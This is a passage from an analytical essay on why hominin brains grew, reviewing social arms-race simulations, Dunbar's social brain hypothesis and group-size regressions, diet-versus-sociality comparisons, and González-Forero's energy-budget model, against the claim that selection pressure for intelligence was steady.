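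The second phase, which Gavrilets and Vose call the cognitive explosion, begins once males learn from one another. Males with room for another strategy now gain more mates, and strategies survive longer because more males remember them. Selection on capacity becomes strongly positive. Capacity evolves faster than learning ability, and both reach high levels within 5,000 to 10,000 generations, or 125,000 to 250,000 years. The strategies in circulation become simpler over time because simple ones spread faster from male to male. Males therefore evolve a memory for many simple strategies, rather than the forward planning that Humphrey had in mind.

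In the saturation phase, growth stops and the net selection on brain size is about zero. Gavrilets and Vose attribute this to the disadvantages of a large brain. That fits learning ability, which settled at an intermediate level. Capacity, however, rose almost to the highest value the model allows, probably because one more strategy increased mating success far more than it reduced survival, as the figures above show. The level at which capacity stopped growing was therefore largely an assumption of the model.

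In the simulation, the final level of ability is also a poor guide to the strength of the pressure. In one set of runs with a maximum capacity of 64, Gavrilets and Vose cut an unbeaten male's number of mates from 20 to 5. Average capacity fell only from 57.0 to 47.5, and learning ability from 0.36 to 0.30. They suggest that cognitive abilities will decline in modern societies, where social success brings fewer extra children, but they warn against applying the model directly to human history.

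### Networks that learn whom to trust

Gavrilets and Vose assumed that individuals who know more strategies win more contests. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, instead let the benefit of intelligence emerge from the games that their simulated individuals played. Each individual was a small artificial neural network, a program made of connected nodes that pass numbers to one another. It received its own and its opponent's payoff from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. It could have up to ten nodes for computing and ten for memory, which mutations added or removed. McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of these nodes. A network with none always cooperated or always defected.

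McNally and colleagues ran ten simulations of 50,000 generations for each of two games. In each generation, 50 networks played repeated rounds against one another and reproduced in proportion to their average payoff minus a penalty for their number of nodes.

| Payoffs to a player | Both cooperate | Both defect | Defects against a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
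| Snowdrift game | 5 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player always does better by defecting. In the snowdrift game, a player does better by cooperating with a defector than by defecting too, so some cooperation (about 23% of moves) persists even if players cannot respond to each other's behaviour.

Networks evolved that responded to their opponents. Some resembled tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and others resembled Pavlov, which repeats its own last move if the payoff was good enough. Some cooperated at first and then defected. Selection for intelligence was strongest when cooperation was rising from its low starting level, because a network with memory could then cooperate selectively with partners that cooperated in return.

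McNally and colleagues also found evidence of an arms race, in which complex strategies select for other complex strategies that can outwit them. In the snowdrift game, selection for intelligence was stronger when more of the population used strategies like tit-for-tat (a rank correlation of 0.20) or Pavlov (0.24). In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.32 respectively when at least half of all moves were cooperative. When cooperation was rarer, they were slightly negative, and stronger selection for intelligence was instead associated with less friendly responsive strategies.

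The feedback in these results is real but modest. With half a million generations per game, even tiny correlations are statistically significant, so their size matters more than their significance, and 0.20 is small. McNally and colleagues measured selection as the covariance between fitness and number of nodes, which is closer to S than to β, so some of the apparent increase in pressure could have been an increase in variation.

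Their simulated populations also went through cycles. When cooperation became common, networks that always cooperated did well without any nodes. Once these networks had spread, defectors could exploit them, and cooperation collapsed. Selection for intelligence rose and fell with the cycle, so social competition could produce pulses of selection even without changes in climate.

### When people became their own main threat

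Neither simulation includes predators, droughts or famine. The zoologist Richard Alexander argued that hominins had nearly come to live in such a world. Once they could deal with predators and find enough food, he thought, they became "their own principal hostile force of nature". Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005) developed his idea in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*. They call a species ecologically dominant if selection from outside causes has become weak compared with selection from interactions among its members. Having no predators is not enough, because lions and eagles can still go hungry or fall ill.

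Flinn and colleagues use ecological dominance to explain why this arms race did not stall like others. Male guppies with larger and more colourful tails attract more females but also more predators, which limits tail size. A hunting party gains little from growing beyond a fairly small size, but an alliance competing with other alliances can always benefit from being larger and better organised than its rivals. Flinn and colleagues see no inherent limit to this process, and they think the resulting social skills helped hominins dominate their surroundings even more.

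They date the change to about 1.8 million years ago, when *Homo erectus* appeared. It had smaller jaws and teeth, ate more meat and used tools more regularly, and hominins had reached Georgia by 1.7 million years ago. Brains grew at the same time and afterwards, as the theory requires. Flinn and colleagues add that later advances in hunting, such as spears by 400,000 years ago and bows by 12,000 years ago, brought no jump in brain size, which counts against the idea that hunting drove the growth.

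This is weak evidence for an arms race. Flinn and colleagues concede that the match between early brain growth and a better diet also supports theories about food. Their fossils and tools show that hominins became better at feeding themselves and occupied new places, but not that competition between people intensified. The absence of jumps is also a problem for their theory, which implies that each gain in dominance should have increased the social pressure on brains. The long pause in brain growth that Gingerich found between about 1.5 million and 700,000 years ago is also hard to explain if an unlimited arms race had started 300,000 years earlier. The faster growth that Püschel and colleagues found in later species fits an arms race better.

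The theory also conflicts with the simulation by Gavrilets and Vose. In *Australopithecus*, males were much larger than females, which in living primates suggests that a few males have many mates. The difference shrank in *Homo erectus*, and Flinn and colleagues infer that males and females had begun to form fairly stable pairs. But the explosion in the simulation depends on winners gaining many mates. Smaller rewards lengthened the dormant phase and lowered the abilities that eventually evolved. If Flinn and colleagues are right about mating, contests for mates were losing importance just as hominin brains began their long growth. Hominins could still have competed for food, allies or safety, but Gavrilets and Vose did not simulate those contests.

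### Why other primates did not run away

Both simulations show only that a runaway could have occurred. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, a study of how people learn to read others' intentions, points out that formal models of cultural learning also produce self-reinforcing brain growth. In *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, Markov and Markov (2020) interpret the Gavrilets and Vose simulation itself as a model of cultural learning, since its strategies could be any useful skill that males copy from one another.

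The simulated runaway also happens much too fast. Markov and Markov estimate that hominin brains tripled in size over about two million years, or 80,000 generations, which is 8 to 16 times as long as the simulated explosion. Gavrilets and Vose set out to explain a burst of growth in *Homo sapiens* lasting a couple of hundred thousand years, but fossil skulls show that most of the increase came earlier. Evolution in their model slowed when they spread each trait over more genes, because selection on each gene was weaker. A larger fitness penalty for big brains would probably have a similar effect. Several short explosions with pauses between them would also fit the skulls. The fossils don't show which of these changes to the model is right.

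The simulation requires only that males compete for mates and can copy useful tricks. Many primates seem to meet these conditions. The longest typical wait for an explosion is 25,000 generations, and the chimpanzee lineage has had well over 100,000 generations since it split from ours, yet chimpanzee brains never grew as ours did. Gavrilets and Vose say they did not aim to explain why the explosion happened only in our lineage. Flinn and colleagues propose that only hominins escaped the outside pressures that hold such arms races back. If they are right, we can learn little about how hard it is to improve a mind from the fact that no other species caught up with humans.

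Comparisons among living animals are also a problem for the general hypothesis. Humphrey himself mentioned that wolves are less intelligent than their complex societies would suggest, and that orangutans are more intelligent than their societies would suggest. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, report that primates with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, deceive one another more often. But they object that hoofed animals also gather in herds, where they could exploit one another, yet have neither large brains nor Machiavellian habits. They add that if group life mostly meant being exploited, it is unclear why primates would stay in groups.

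Byrne, who helped to found the hypothesis, now thinks it cannot be a complete explanation. Brain size increases with group size in many primates, but some monkeys live in larger groups than any ape, and apes, not monkeys, show signs of understanding what others know or want. Some crows and parrots show similar signs, although they do not live in especially large groups. Byrne thinks good perception and memory are enough for most social manoeuvring in animals. Apes stand apart from monkeys in technical skill, such as learning a sequence of coordinated hand movements to prepare food. Still, he does not consider the hypothesis refuted, because researchers disagree about whether it requires social life to be the main cause of intelligence or only one of several, and they have no measure of intelligence that works across species.

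### How the pressure would have changed

Verbal versions of the hypothesis predict that feedback increases the pressure over time. Humphrey expected the process to stop eventually, so the pressure would rise and then level off, while Flinn and colleagues saw no inherent limit. In the simulation by Gavrilets and Vose, contests depend on the difference between two males' strategies, so knowing one more strategy brings the same advantage whether rivals know two or thirty. Once males have plenty of strategies to copy, the benefit of extra brain capacity therefore stays about the same while its disadvantages keep growing. The net pressure jumps from slightly negative to strongly positive and then declines. McNally and colleagues found that the pressure came in something closer to pulses.

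Yudkowsky's argument requires steady selection pressure, which none of these scenarios provides, but there is little evidence that hominins went through any of them. Apart from brain growth itself, the evidence consists of comparisons among living primates, which give mixed results, and signs that hominins had become better at surviving, which other theories explain equally well. If an arms race did take place, it probably needed a trigger that was missing in other primates, and brains then grew more slowly and less evenly than the models predict.

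In such a race, greater ability helps mostly by putting an individual ahead of rivals. In the Gavrilets and Vose simulation that is its only benefit, because strategies that both rivals know cancel out. Suppose every male has learned the same strategies, with learning ability at 0.33 and capacity at 85% of its maximum, close to the values that evolved. Each male then averages one mate, as at the start, but about 10% of children now die because of their brains. Selection strongly favoured every step towards this outcome, even though it leaves no one with an advantage.

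Other social skills are less positional. In McNally's prisoner's dilemma, two players who recognise each other as trustworthy get 6 each, while two defectors get 2 each, so intelligence can increase the total payoff. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* contrasts the Machiavellian hypothesis, which applies where interests conflict and deceiving others is advantageous, with the Vygotskian hypothesis that intelligence evolved because people had to coordinate to reach shared goals. The more this coordination mattered to hominins, the more closely their reproductive success would have followed what they could achieve with their intelligence.

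Abilities that evolved for outwitting rivals can have other uses. Humphrey believed that the same intelligence later produced philosophy and science, though he thought it was better suited to dealing with people than with things. He suggested that a gambler who keeps betting on red because red has lost so often is treating the roulette wheel like a person who will eventually give in.

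## Group size and the social brain hypothesis

In 1992 the psychologist Robin Dunbar proposed that primates evolved large brains because they live in large groups that depend on personal relationships. In his social brain hypothesis, as in Humphrey's account, primates need intelligence mainly for dealing with one another, but Dunbar emphasized keeping a group together more than outwitting its members. If Dunbar is right, selection pressure for intelligence in hominins depended on the size of their groups and how demanding the relationships within them were.

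### Holding a group together

Living in a group protects primates from predators, but Dunbar and Shultz emphasize its serious disadvantages. A larger group eats more of the nearby food, so its members have to travel further. Grooming, which maintains friendships, takes time away from feeding, and social stress can disrupt a female's reproductive cycle. Animals that cannot manage these tensions drift apart. Primates mostly live in stable groups, in which each animal has close ties to some members and looser ties to others. Dunbar claims that the size of an animal's neocortex limits how many such ties it can maintain.

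The mental work of keeping track of relationships could grow faster than the group. An animal in a group of 50 has 49 companions, but the group contains 1,225 pairs whose friendly or hostile relationships might affect that animal. A group of 150 is three times as large but contains 11,175 pairs, about nine times as many.

In Dunbar's account, a clever animal gains because its group stays together, which benefits most of the others too, whereas in an arms race of deceit it gains at its companions' expense. Dunbar and Shultz argue that deceit would tend to break groups up, so deceit is more likely to be a consequence of large groups than the reason for them. They also report that group size predicts brain size well in primates but not in other mammals or birds, where species with large brains tend to form lasting pairs. This suggests the closeness of relationships can matter as much as their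 number.

### The regression and the number 150

Dunbar compared primate genera using the neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. With N for average group size and C for the ratio, his best-fitting line was:

log₁₀ N = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀ C

The human ratio is about 4.1, for which the line predicts a group of 148, usually rounded to 150. A ratio of 3 gives a group of 51, and a 10% error in the ratio changes the predicted group size by more than a third. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, a genetics paper that borrows Dunbar's figure of 150, gives a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 230 for it. The paper adds that Dunbar meant the figure as an upper value, which groups approach only under extreme environmental stress.

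Counts of people's acquaintances come close to the prediction. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* lists eleven estimates that average 154, from sources such as Christmas card lists, wedding invitations, phone records and Facebook. But these sources measure different things, and the total depends on who counts as an acquaintance. Other researchers have found quite different group sizes.

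Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the calculation with more species. They used Bayesian models and generalized least squares regression, correcting for shared ancestry in both because closely related species resemble one another for reasons other than their way of life.

| Method | Brain measure | Species | Predicted human group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
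| Bayesian | Neocortex, allowing for rest of brain | 71 | 69 | 4 to 292 |
| Bayesian | Neocortex ratio | 71 | 109 | 5 to 520 |
| Bayesian | Brain weight, allowing for body weight | 142 | 80 | 4 to 330 |
| Least squares | Neocortex, allowing for rest of brain | 71 | 16 | 2 to 128 |
| Least squares | Neocortex ratio | 71 | 42 | 5 to 336 |
| Least squares | Brain weight, allowing for body weight | 142 | 24 | 3 to 176 |

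All six intervals include 10, and five of them include 150. Lindenfors and colleagues conclude that naming any one number is futile. They add that such a regression predicts an average, so it could not reveal an upper limit on human relationships.

The intervals of Lindenfors and colleagues are probably so much wider than Dunbar's because they include the scatter of single species around the line, as a prediction for one species must. Dunbar's interval seems to reflect how precisely the data fix the height of the line at the human ratio. The criticism weakens the case for the number 150 more than the case for the hypothesis, which needs only a general tendency for bigger groups to go with bigger brains. But it also means that a hominin species with a given brain could have lived in groups of almost any size.

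### Diet against group size

In 2017 DeCasien, Williams and Higham also challenged the general tendency in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. They compared more than 140 species and found that fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters of the same body size. Group size and other social measures did not predict brain size once they accounted for body size and how closely the species were related. *Why big brains?*, a later comparison of primates and carnivores, partly supports this result. Every best-fitting model for primates included some measure of diet, but two measures of sociality were also linked to whole-brain volume.

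Dunbar and Shultz accept that diet matters, but they treat it as a constraint. A large brain and a large group both take a lot of energy, so a species that needed them for social reasons would first have had to find better food. Diet would then predict brain size even if social life had created the need for a large brain. That may be true, but the same reasoning can turn almost any ecological finding into support for the social brain hypothesis. Dunbar and Shultz also point out that nearly all the evidence in this field is correlational.

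The results also depend heavily on which other variables are included in the analysis. *Whatever you want*, an earlier paper by the three researchers who re-estimated Dunbar's number, showed this with p-values. A p-value is the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the observed one if no real link exists, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. In one set of analyses, the p-value ranged from 0.039 to 0.78 for the number of males in a group and from 0.14 to 0.70 for fruit in the diet. For the number of females it stayed below 0.05, ranging from 0.0003 to 0.015. A link with fruit that other researchers had reported as significant was no longer significant in a larger dataset.

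*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 earlier studies. Eleven found a link between some measure of group size and the size of the brain or part of it, and seven found a link with diet. Of the three largest studies, two found a link with diet but not group size, and the third found the reverse.

Grabowski and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to the usual statistical method, which assumes that brains adapt immediately when a species changes its way of life. They instead let each species' brain size move towards an optimum at a limited speed, which they estimated from the data. Their best model for 128 species included leaf eating, mating system and group size. Leaf eating was associated with smaller brains, and a more complex social life was associated with larger ones. Together the three factors explained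 31% of the variation in brain size that remained after accounting for body mass. Since body mass explains around 80% of the total variation, the three factors account for only about 6% of the differences in brain size among primates.

This seems the best of the comparisons because it models adaptation explicitly and allows for measurement error. It supports a modest role for social life, alongside one for diet.

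### From living species to history

Even a perfect correlation between group size and brain size among living primates would not show how strong selection was at any time in the past. Larger groups may have favoured larger brains, larger brains may have allowed larger groups, or something else may have increased both. If brains in each species have already reached the size that suits its groups, the selection gradient β on brain size is now zero in all of them, and the regression reflects only the brain sizes that evolved, not the strength of the selection that produced them.

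Suppose a population lives in groups of 50 and has reached the neocortex ratio that matches that size on Dunbar's line, about 3.0. Its groups then grow to 75 and stay at that size. The matching ratio is now about 3.4, so individuals with a larger neocortex leave more offspring and β becomes positive. As the population approaches the new ratio, β falls back to zero, although living in a group of 75 is still just as demanding. Selection in a large, stable group therefore maintains brain size but does not increase it.

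Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026) argue in *Through Time and Across Traits* that brain size settles at an optimum if a larger brain brings a fixed benefit while its disadvantages increase with size, so long-lasting growth requires a problem that keeps growing.

Grabowski and colleagues caution that their method, when applied only to living species, can show whether brains grew faster under one way of life than another, but not whether they grew at all. In one analysis, they also estimated that relative brain size in primates takes about 49 million years to move halfway to a new optimum, with a lower limit of about 23 million years and no upper limit. If that is roughly right, the brains of living primates partly reflect how their distant ancestors lived. Hominin brains tripled in about three million years, so either their optimum moved very far or they responded much faster than primate brains usually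 do.

### Group sizes that come from skulls

Fossils don't show how large hominin groups were, so researchers often estimate the neocortex ratio from braincase volume and use the regression to convert it into a group size. A ratio of 3.0 gives a group of 51, and a ratio of 3.5 gives a group of 86.

Group sizes calculated from brain size cannot explain why brains grew. Even if every hominin had lived in a band of 30, the calculated group size would still have risen as skulls grew. Ben‐Dor and Barkai raise the same objection, and add that researchers who rely on calculated group sizes cannot test whether groups or brains grew first. They promote a rival theory, in which hominins hunted the largest animals until only smaller, more elusive prey remained, but their objection does not depend on it.

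A test therefore needs evidence about social life that does not come from the skulls. Such tests are uncommon. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* notes that researchers have proposed many causes of hominin brain growth but have rarely tested them formally.

In one of the few tests, researchers compared the volumes of 175 hominin skulls, between 1.9 million and 10,000 years old, with several possible causes of brain growth. For each skull's site, they recorded the latitude, the prevalence of harmful parasites, the average temperature and how much it varied over the year. They also used two measures of how unstable the climate was at the time and a stand-in for population density. Density, climate instability and temperature variation each helped to predict brain size when the other variables were held constant. Density explained the most variation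 that no other variable could explain, and the researchers concluded that social competition was the main cause of brain growth.

This avoids the circularity, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Brain size and population density probably both increased towards the present, and two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate even if neither affects the other. Larger brains may also have increased density by helping hominins feed more people in the same area. Density also differs from group size, since a crowded region can contain many small bands. If density did drive brain growth, it could have acted through rivalry between people as easily as through the work of maintaining relationships.

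Shultz, Nelson and Dunbar (2012), in *Hominin cognitive evolution*, tested whether climate could explain the timing of brain growth. They found jumps in brain size about 1.8 million, 1 million and 100,000 years ago, as well as gradual growth within *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. In Africa, growth within *Homo* was gradual, while in Europe and Asia brains became larger in steps about 400,000 and 100,000 years ago, as hominins migrated there. The periods of rapid growth did not match long-term climate trends or changes in how unpredictable the climate was. Shultz and colleagues note that the latest jump coincided with changes in population and the appearance of fully modern language.

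Even if climate had no effect, that would not show that group size did. Shultz and colleagues may also have been wrong to rule out climate, because they used records of global sea level and of dust in the Indian Ocean. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses*, a follow-up with more local records, found that the largest jump coincided with a period when lakes covered an unusually large part of the East African Rift. The dates of the pulses are also uncertain, since the jump about 1 million years ago falls in the middle of the long standstill that Gingerich found.

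Stone tools offer some independent evidence about contact between people. Ben‐Dor and Barkai compiled the longest distances over which hominins moved stone from its source. The distances rose from a local scale in the earliest toolmaking they cover, roughly two million years ago or more, to several hundred kilometres about 20,000 years ago. This increase is what one would expect if hominin social networks had expanded to include ties with distant groups, but it could also mean that people walked further.

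### What would keep the pressure rising

Under the social brain hypothesis, selection pressure lasts only while groups keep growing or relationships keep getting harder to manage. If Dunbar's line is a guide, each added member raises the neocortex ratio by less as groups get larger. When a group grows from 50 to 100, the matching ratio rises by about 0.67, but the next 50 members add only about 0.47. For the ratio to grow at a steady percentage rate, group size would have to grow at more than three times that rate. Group size alone therefore cannot easily explain the faster brain growth that Püschel and colleagues found in later species.

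Larger brains could have made larger groups possible, which would then have favoured still larger brains. Dunbar and Shultz describe how bigger groups need more food, more travel and more time for grooming, and these demands would eventually have stopped the feedback. Selection pressure would have risen at first and then fallen towards zero as groups stopped growing. If outside changes, such as more dangerous predators, had made larger groups necessary, each change would instead have produced a pulse of selection.

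Relationships could also have become harder to manage while groups stayed the same size. Pair-living birds and mammals tend to have large brains, so the shift towards stable pairs that Flinn and colleagues infer for *Homo erectus* could have raised the selection pressure for intelligence, but probably only once. Language and ties between separate bands could have kept adding demands for longer, because people had more to remember about one another and more distant relationships to maintain. Nobody has measured how these demands changed over time, so the hypothesis is compatible with rising pressure but gives no reason to expect it throughout human evolution.

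How much the advantage came from outdoing other groups depends on why people lived in groups. If they did so for protection against predators, a group of 150 was just as safe whether its neighbours numbered 50 or 500. A mind that could hold such a group together was useful whatever the neighbours' abilities, and selection for it is evidence of what better minds can do. If the main danger came from other people, a group had to be larger or better organised than its rivals, and every improvement among the neighbours increased the pressure to match it.

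## Food, climate and the energy cost of brains

Ecological intelligence hypotheses hold that hominins needed large brains mainly to find food, extract it from shells, soil or animals, and process it so that they could digest it. These hypotheses don't include the feedback that drives a social arms race, so they imply that selection pressure changed only when food or climate did.

Food could also matter in the way that Hubbe and Harvati favour, by making large brains easier to sustain.

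Studies of living animals link brain size to food at least as strongly as to social life. In primates, brain size is linked to diet, and *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* reports that primates that travel further each day, presumably because their food is harder to find, also have larger brains. Population density, a stand-in for social demands, had a much weaker effect on whole-brain size. Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, compared 1,886 bird species and found a clear link between brain size and how a species forages. Social bonds and territorial behaviour also had effects, but in directions that do not support the social brain hypothesis. These comparisons are of little help in working out how the pressure on hominins changed over time, which requires a model or dated evidence.

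### How a growing body pays for its brain

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, calculated which brain and body sizes would evolve under different kinds of challenge. Their model follows a female from birth to menopause and divides her body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. The figures below are those González-Forero lists for the version that produces human-sized brains.

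- **Budget.** Her energy budget increases with her body mass and with her efficiency at obtaining energy, which runs from 0 to 1.
- **Upkeep.** She first pays to maintain the tissue she has. A kilogram of brain uses 313 megajoules a year and a kilogram of ordinary body tissue uses 30.
- **Growth.** The rest of the budget pays for new tissue. Her genes set the share that goes to each of the three tissues at each age.
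- **Skill.** Half of the brain's energy pays for learning and remembering skills, which the model measures in terabytes. Remembering one terabyte uses 50 megajoules a year, so adult skill settles at 0.5 × 313 / 50, or about 3.1 terabytes per kilogram of brain.
- **Food.** Greater skill makes her more efficient at obtaining energy. When a child fails at a task, her mother's help makes up for part of the loss, but this help shrinks as she grows.
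- **Offspring.** Her fertility is proportional to the amount of reproductive tissue she has at each age.

A girl who grows a large brain has less energy for the rest of her body and for early reproduction, but she obtains more food as an adult. Ordinary tissue needs little energy to maintain and increases the total energy available, so a larger body can help to fuel a larger brain.

She faces four kinds of challenge, in fixed proportions throughout her life: obtaining food alone, obtaining it with a partner, competing for it against another individual, and joining a partner to compete for it against another pair. Her chance of success is C / (C + D), where C is her competence, which grows with skill, and D is the difficulty. D is fixed when she faces nature, but when she faces a rival it is the rival's competence, so it evolves along with her own.

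González-Forero and Gardner then searched for a way of allocating energy that no rare mutant could beat. They started with a population using one allocation, computed which allocation would be best for a rare mutant in it, switched the whole population to that allocation, and repeated until the best allocation was the one everyone already used.

### A fixed problem and a changing one

The formula for success shows why a fixed food problem would exert less and less selection pressure. González-Forero and Gardner tried two rules for how competence (C) grows with skill. Under the exponential rule, C = e^(0.6 × skill), and the benefit of each further terabyte of skill shrinks slowly. Under the power rule, C is skill raised to a power, and the benefit shrinks quickly. The table shows how many percentage points each terabyte adds to the success rate, at a difficulty of 1.15 (the value for human-sized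 brains) and without the mother's help. For comparison, the power rule uses the same difficulty and an exponent of 0.6.

| Terabyte of skill gained | Against nature, exponential rule | Against nature, power rule | Against a rival who was equal until then, exponential rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.8 | 10.3 | 14.6 |
| Second | 13.0 | 5.8 | 14.6 |
| Third | 9.8 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| Fourth | 6.5 | 2.9 | 14.6 |
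| Fifth | 4.0 | 2.3 | 14.6 |

Someone with four terabytes succeeds 91% of the time under the exponential rule, so a fifth terabyte adds little, though it takes as much brain tissue as the first. Selection for a larger brain therefore weakens as the population gets better at feeding itself, and it stops when the extra food no longer supplies the energy the extra tissue uses. Against an equally skilled rival, the advantage of one more terabyte never shrinks, but once the rival catches up, both succeed half the time, as they did when neither had any skill.

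A change in diet or climate can restart selection. If the difficulty doubles, the success rate of someone with four terabytes falls from 91% to 83%, and a fifth terabyte adds 7.0 points instead of 4.0. Once the population has gained about 1.2 terabytes, success is back at 91% and the extra benefit is gone, so a single change produces only a temporary pulse of selection.

Food could also produce a steady pressure if it became harder to obtain by the same percentage in every period. Skill would then have to rise by the same amount each time, and the benefit of further skill would stay constant. Ben-Dor and Barkai's theory that prey became ever more elusive could work this way. If prey shrank at an even rate, their theory comes closest of the explanations so far to the steady pressure Yudkowsky assumed.

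In this model, each gain in skill brings in less extra food, which weakens the pressure for intelligence. Yudkowsky's argument is about a different kind of diminishing returns. The model assumes that every kilogram of brain supports the same 3.1 terabytes, so the returns from brain to cognition are constant. It therefore cannot show whether better minds were harder to evolve.

### The mixture that gave a human-sized brain

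González-Forero and Gardner ran the model with every combination of the four challenges that the model could solve. The predicted brains and bodies were closest to those of modern women when about 60% of challenges were against nature alone, 30% against nature with a partner, 10% between pairs, and almost none between individuals. The predicted brain weighed 1.28 kg, compared with an observed average of 1.31 kg. The model also reproduced the timing of childhood, adolescence and adulthood fairly well, but not the growth of the brain early in childhood.

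These percentages describe how often an individual meets each kind of challenge, so the 30% for cooperation does not mean that cooperation caused 30% of the brain's growth. In the model, cooperation makes brains smaller, because a partner's skill can replace one's own. An earlier version with no social challenges produced brains and bodies about as large as those of Neanderthals, whose brains were larger than ours.

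Competition between individuals enlarged the brain under the exponential rule, but bodies stayed too small because clever rivals made food harder to get. When competition was moderately common, some simulated populations stopped investing in brains altogether and reproduced early, and others went through cycles. In the arms race that Gavrilets and Vose simulated, a brain at its maximum size barely reduced survival. Such a race seems much harder to sustain when brains use a realistic amount of energy.

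Human-sized brains evolved only under the exponential rule, while the best fits for earlier species, up to *Homo erectus*, used the power rule. González-Forero and Gardner attribute the steep rise in relative brain size between *Homo ergaster*, an early African relative of *H. erectus*, and the later *H. heidelbergensis* to a switch from the power rule to the exponential rule. As the table shows, the switch makes a fourth terabyte more than twice as valuable, so the model implies that the pressure for intelligence rose at that point. The model does not explain why. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that people could keep learning useful things because others had already accumulated them, but the model contains no culture. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, a commentary on the work, calls ecological challenges the clear winner but considers any link with culture speculative.

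There are reasons to doubt the percentages themselves:

- **Tuning.** González-Forero and Gardner chose nine values, including the cost of memory and the effectiveness of skill, partly because they reproduced human growth when every challenge was ecological. That gave ecological challenges a head start. With values chosen under mostly social challenges, the best mixture might have been different.
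- **Flexibility.** For each species, they fitted two numbers, adult brain mass and adult body mass, by varying three independent proportions and the shape of two formulas. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that the mixture is correct. The model is not infinitely flexible, though, since no mixture gave a close fit for *Australopithecus afarensis* or for two small-brained species of *Homo*.
- **Sensitivity.** McElreath points out that some predicted sizes depend on details such as how exactly skill turns into reproductive success.
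- **Missing males.** The population consists only of females who compete for food. The result that competition between individuals was unimportant does not apply to the contests between males for mates that Gavrilets and Vose simulated.

The model is still better evidence about causes than a correlation across living species, because it specifies how each challenge would change the brain. It gives good reason to think that energy limits social arms races, but the exact division into 60, 30 and 10 percent is much less certain.

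### Brains that grow without direct selection

In 2024 González-Forero put the same model into a mathematical framework that calculates evolution step by step rather than only its endpoint. The framework separates direct selection on a trait from genetic links that change the trait when others are selected. As noted in the section on fossil skulls, the model has no direct selection for a larger brain, a larger body or greater skill.

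In the model, every individual has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, and fertility depends only on the mass of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Two females with the same follicle mass at every age therefore have the same expected number of offspring, however much their brains differ in size. As a result, the selection gradient β is zero for brain size and positive for follicle mass.

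Brains grow because mutations that enlarge them also change the number of follicles. A girl who puts more energy into her brain has fewer follicles when young but obtains more food later and so has more follicles as an adult. The change in brain size is a sum over all ages:

change in brain size ∝ Σ (covariance of brain size with follicles at age j) × (selection on follicles at age j)

Suppose, in invented units, that the covariance is −1 at age 15 and +4 at age 30, and that selection on follicles is 0.03 at 15 and 0.02 at 30. Multiplying covariance by selection at each age and adding the results gives −0.03 + 0.08 = +0.05, so the brain grows even though selection is weaker at the later age. This calculation uses the multi-trait equation Δz = Gβ. Selection on body weight alone enlarged the brain in the same way in the first section's invented population.

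The simulated ancestors had brains and bodies of australopithecine size. González-Forero then gave them fewer cooperative and more ecological challenges and replaced the power rule with the exponential rule. These changes immediately affected development, and adult brains reached about 0.6 kg, near the size in *Homo habilis*. Over the following generations, brains grew to about 1.3 kg. The changes altered the genetic link between brain and follicles, while the trait under direct selection stayed the same.

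*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes the human brain in this model as a spandrel, a by-product of selection on something else. An earlier analysis had concluded that selection on brain size itself must have driven the growth, but González-Forero objects that that analysis assumed that selection on other traits did not matter and that genetic covariances stayed constant.

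Intelligence was useful to the simulated hominins because they depended on it for food. Their skill affected reproduction only through food and follicles, so its effect disappears when follicles are held constant. By the same reasoning, there would be no direct selection for a cheetah's speed if speed only helped it get meat and meat only helped it have more cubs.

The phrase "selection for intelligence" can therefore mean two things. Direct selection is the effect of intelligence on reproduction when all other traits stay the same. Total selection also includes the effects intelligence has through other traits, such as being better fed. Yudkowsky's argument needs only total selection, because he reasons that brains grew as long as extra cognition remained a net benefit. In the model, total selection on skill stayed positive throughout the expansion but weakened over time. Total selection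 on brain size was positive at first and typically slightly negative by the end. If selection pressure means total selection, the model contradicts the premise that the pressure was steady.

In the model, selection acted directly on the same trait throughout, yet brains more than doubled after a change in living conditions altered the genetic covariances. Someone who looked only at the skulls might wrongly conclude that selection for intelligence had become stronger, or that minds had become easier to improve.

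How far this applies to real hominins is uncertain, because the outcome depends on the starting point and some of the predicted histories are wrong. When the simulated ancestors had small bodies, brains under the human mixture of challenges shrank to nothing. If each step of the simulation lasts 11,500 years, as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles roughly assume, the simulated brains of *H. heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals reach their final size within about 1.1 million years of a *habilis*-like ancestor, much earlier than fossils show. In the run for *H. habilis*, brain size swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g.

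González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point to genetic links between brains and fertility, such as the many genes active in both the brain and the testis. But in the model the link arises because a cleverer female eats better, and shared gene activity provides little evidence about whether that happened.

### When brains become cheaper

An average woman in the data has a brain of 1.31 kg and a body of 51.1 kg. In the model, the upkeep of her brain takes about 410 megajoules a year and that of the rest of her body about 1,490, so the brain's share is 22%, close to the usual estimate of a fifth. A brain of 0.45 kg, about the size found in hominins three million years ago, would need about 270 megajoules less a year, or roughly 180 kilocalories less a day.

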